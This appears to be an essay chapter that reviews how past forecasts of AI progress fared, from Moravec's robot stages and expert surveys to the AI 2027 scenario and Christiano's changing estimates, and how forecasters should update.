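| Lizard-like, by 2010 | 20 billion | Almost any simple chore that someone had programmed |
| Mouse-like | 100 billion | Learn from success and failure |
| Monkey-like | 5 trillion | Learn quickly by rehearsing in simulation |
| Human-like, by 2040 | 100 trillion | Move freely and think as well as a person |

The hardware came earlier than forecast. By 2022 an expensive gaming chip could do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, though these are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions. But in 2010 there was no robot that could do almost any simple chore, and in 2026 the humanoids at ZhaoFeng still needed long practice just to hold one kind of part.

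One reason is that Moravec calculated the computing power needed to run a mind, which is far less than the power needed to create one. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A computer doing 100 trillion operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to do that. Goldberg argues that robots have also lacked data to learn from. Reliability was another problem. Moravec reported that customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. He thought a robot had to run for six months without trouble.

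Moravec also got the order of the stages wrong, since AI wrote essays and proved theorems before it could tidy a room. He knew that calculation was easy for computers and perception was hard, and he attributed this to the hundreds of millions of years over which perception had evolved. He still expected machines to gain the animal skills first, because he thought those skills needed less computing power.

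He said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after their computers had matched the whole brain. Handling objects delicately may now be such a skill, but it would count against him only if more data and better hands also failed to produce it, and nobody has tried either at full scale. His prediction that cheap computing power would do more for AI than anything else has held up well, since modern AI did need enormous amounts of it.

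### A panel from 2017

IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) asked a group of well-known technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain:

| Forecaster | Answer |
|---|---|
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Soon |
| Ray Kurzweil | By 2029 |
| Nick Bostrom | Credible within a small number of decades, but very uncertain |
| Gary Marcus | Perhaps 20 to 50 years |
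| Martine Rothblatt | In the 21st century |
| Robin Hanson | Within a century or so by copying brains, otherwise two to four centuries |
| Rodney Brooks | Well over 100 years, maybe many hundreds |

The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters defined the goal differently. Brooks changed the question to ask about machines as conscious as humans, while Marcus answered it for machines that could read, understand and reason about new situations. But Schmidhuber and Hanson were trying to answer the same question. Schmidhuber based his forecast on hardware, as Moravec had, and pointed out that computing was getting about ten times cheaper every five years.

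Brooks will have been wrong by almost ninety years or more if such a machine arrives in 2029, and Kurzweil by over a century if it arrives in 2150. Either way, most of these forecasters knew a lot about AI and were still wrong by decades, so one expert's confidence in a date is weak evidence that the date is right.

### Always twenty years away

In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 95 dated predictions. Over a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of the decade in which they were made. Simon's forecast of twenty years is typical. Few people will check a prediction that far ahead, though the date is still soon enough to interest them.

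The collection may lean toward early dates, because it contains whatever statements people happened to find, and someone who expects AI soon is more likely to publish a date. Armstrong and Sotala also had to turn vague remarks into single years. They concluded that experts' predictions looked like everybody else's, but in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed that she was right. The public data did not record who was an expert.

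Until human-level AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and nobody can yet show that any was too late. This limits any study of past forecasts, as it would have limited a study of predictions about powered flight in 1902. To see whether people also predict dates that are too late, one has to look at things AI has already done.

### Forecasts that were too late

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, each of them asking researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The table gives the median dates:

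| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines could automate every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first date hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years closer in a single year, during which ChatGPT was released. The latest edition wasn't published until September 2026, so its forecast of 2042 predates nearly all the progress that the current argument is about.

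Forecasts are later when researchers are asked how likely an event is within a set number of years than when they are asked for the year it becomes 50% likely. Answers also varied by region. In 2016, researchers from Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, and those from North America expected it in 74. Both groups presumably read the same papers, so the difference probably doesn't come from the evidence.

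The 2016 survey also asked about narrower tasks, and people can now check some of the answers:

| Task | Median date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | In November 2026, Erdil was still predicting roughly human speed for the next year |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for students | About 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on a paper where the best human scored 90 |

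The researchers' forecast for laundry was too early and their forecast for mathematics was 25 years too late, so applying a single correction to all their dates would make some of them less accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error over a shorter period. In 2022 it asked how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6% on average and superforecasters 2.3%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Across this and three other questions about AI tests, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. Four questions on closely related skills are a small sample, but Todd found that both groups also underestimated progress in the 18 months before autumn 2026, which makes bad luck a less likely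 explanation.

### The record of *AI 2027*

Before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario published in 2021. He told it year by year, objecting that most such stories are "written backwards" from an ending the author has already chosen. More than a year before ChatGPT, he described training runs costing over $100 million, restrictions on chip exports and models that reason in steps. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to have split the internet into hostile territories by now, which has not happened to anything like that degree.

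When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's co-author Scott Alexander told Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that the median outcome for such a forecast was "being totally humiliated". By Rodriguez's account, Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence was then 2027. He later moved it to 2029, partly because AI slowed programmers down in a METR trial. Newspapers reported this as a retreat. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises the group's reply in January 2026 that its members had never been confident of 2027. The reply is fair, but readers were always likely to remember the year in the scenario's title better than its authors' probabilities.

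In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that what it could measure had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months, until about March 2028, which is close to the date Kokotajlo gave in April 2026 for an automated coder.

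He and Lifland then moved their medians for the automated coder again:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Turn of the year 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About the end of 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the AI Futures Project wrote, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November its forecasters put even the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. They also judged that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, though nine months earlier they had found measurable progress well behind it. Both judgments can be true, because the earlier one covered test scores and revenue in 2025 and the later one covered AI's effect on research in late 2026. Still, in 2025 a METR trial of only 16 programmers helped push Kokotajlo's date later, and in 2026 a METR study of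 a single company helped push it earlier.

### Christiano in 2023 and 2026

In an interview with Patel in autumn 2023, Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Manifold Markets' *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?* describes these figures as the chance of an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast array of collectors around the sun, though people often quote them as his forecast for AGI. Being able to build one could mean only being able to design it, but the person running the market ruled that the AI must also command the industry to build it. Traders gave a 49% chance by 2050 and a 54% chance of later or never, which inconsistently add up to 103%.

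A 15% chance spread evenly over the roughly six years to 2030 is about 2.6% a year. In November 2026 Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within one year at a third, about 13 times as much. The comparison exaggerates how far he moved, because his new figure assumes that nobody slows down, and because a superintelligence in a data centre might still be years from building anything around the sun. But these differences can hardly explain the whole increase.

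His estimates of a takeover are even harder to compare. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows his spring 2023 estimate of a 22% chance that AI ever takes over. The "coin flip" of 2026 applies only if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way, so the two figures are consistent.

In 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky compared their odds of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano gave about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. An AI did win gold by then, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though neither of them expected it. Christiano now says that progress has been "way faster than I anticipated". Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him as saying that this was already true a year earlier.

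### Learning or instability

A forecaster who learns from evidence has to change her mind, so revising a predicted date isn't a fault in itself. But she should avoid revising it in a direction she could have predicted. If she expects next month's news to make her date earlier, she should move it earlier now.

The *AI 2027* forecasters moved later once and then earlier three times. Half the time, four coin tosses split three to one, so this pattern alone could easily be chance. But the AI Impacts surveys have also moved earlier, and so has Erdil. In spring 2025 Patel summed up Erdil's view as another 30 years until AI could do all remote work, and by November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. So many changes in one direction suggest that people had been reacting too slowly, which is Mowshowitz's complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time*. They may also have been copying each other,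 since several openly give weight to one another's dates.

It is also possible to check whether a forecaster changes her estimates too much. If she starts at 15% and always weighs evidence correctly, the sum of her squared changes until the answer is known should average 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. Redwood Research reported in 2026 that a forecaster had raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, a change whose square is only about 0.02. He called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they shift when he thinks again, but one jump of this size is normal, while going back and forth every month would not be.

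Some of the movement in forecasts is certainly noise. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he gave different numbers on different days, usually without any new evidence. In one of his November lectures he saw meaningful risk of a takeover within six to 12 months, and in another, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), within six to 18 months. Forecasts from models can be just as loose, though less obviously. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* notes that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how fast the growth of time horizons steepens, can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on what the setting should be, so a two-year change in the model's forecast may come from new evidence or only from a new guess.

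The forecasts for 2027 will soon be tested. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* warns that if nothing dramatic happens, some people will call everyone who thought it possible "discredited". A rough calculation shows how much credit those forecasters should lose. Suppose a reader equally trusts two forecasters, one who gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and one who gives 10%. If it doesn't arrive, the reader's trust should shift from 50–50 to about 31–69, because the first forecaster gave that outcome 40% and the second gave it 90%. If it does arrive, the reader's trust should shift to about 86–14. A quiet year would therefore count against the early forecasts, unless it was quiet because companies slowed down, but it would not refute them.

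### What has held up best

Forecasts that extend a measured trend by a year or two have done well, though they have mostly underestimated the speed of progress. Extending METR's original trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 gave a time horizon of about four hours by spring 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Growth was exponential, as forecast, and the estimate was two doublings too low. That was still far more accurate than most experts' intuitions about AI progress in mathematics.

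Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have mostly been too early. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In early 2026 he said this had happened at Anthropic but conceded it wasn't true everywhere, and Mowshowitz calls the prediction "still clearly wrong". In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the political writer Richard Hanania says he thinks people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are.

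Forecasts of when AI as a whole will reach human level have the worst record, because they combine skills that arrive decades apart. A superhuman AI researcher is more like the milestones that experts predicted too late, since much of its work is mental and a computer can check some of it. Self-sufficient AI is more like Moravec's robots and the laundry milestone, which the same experts predicted too early.
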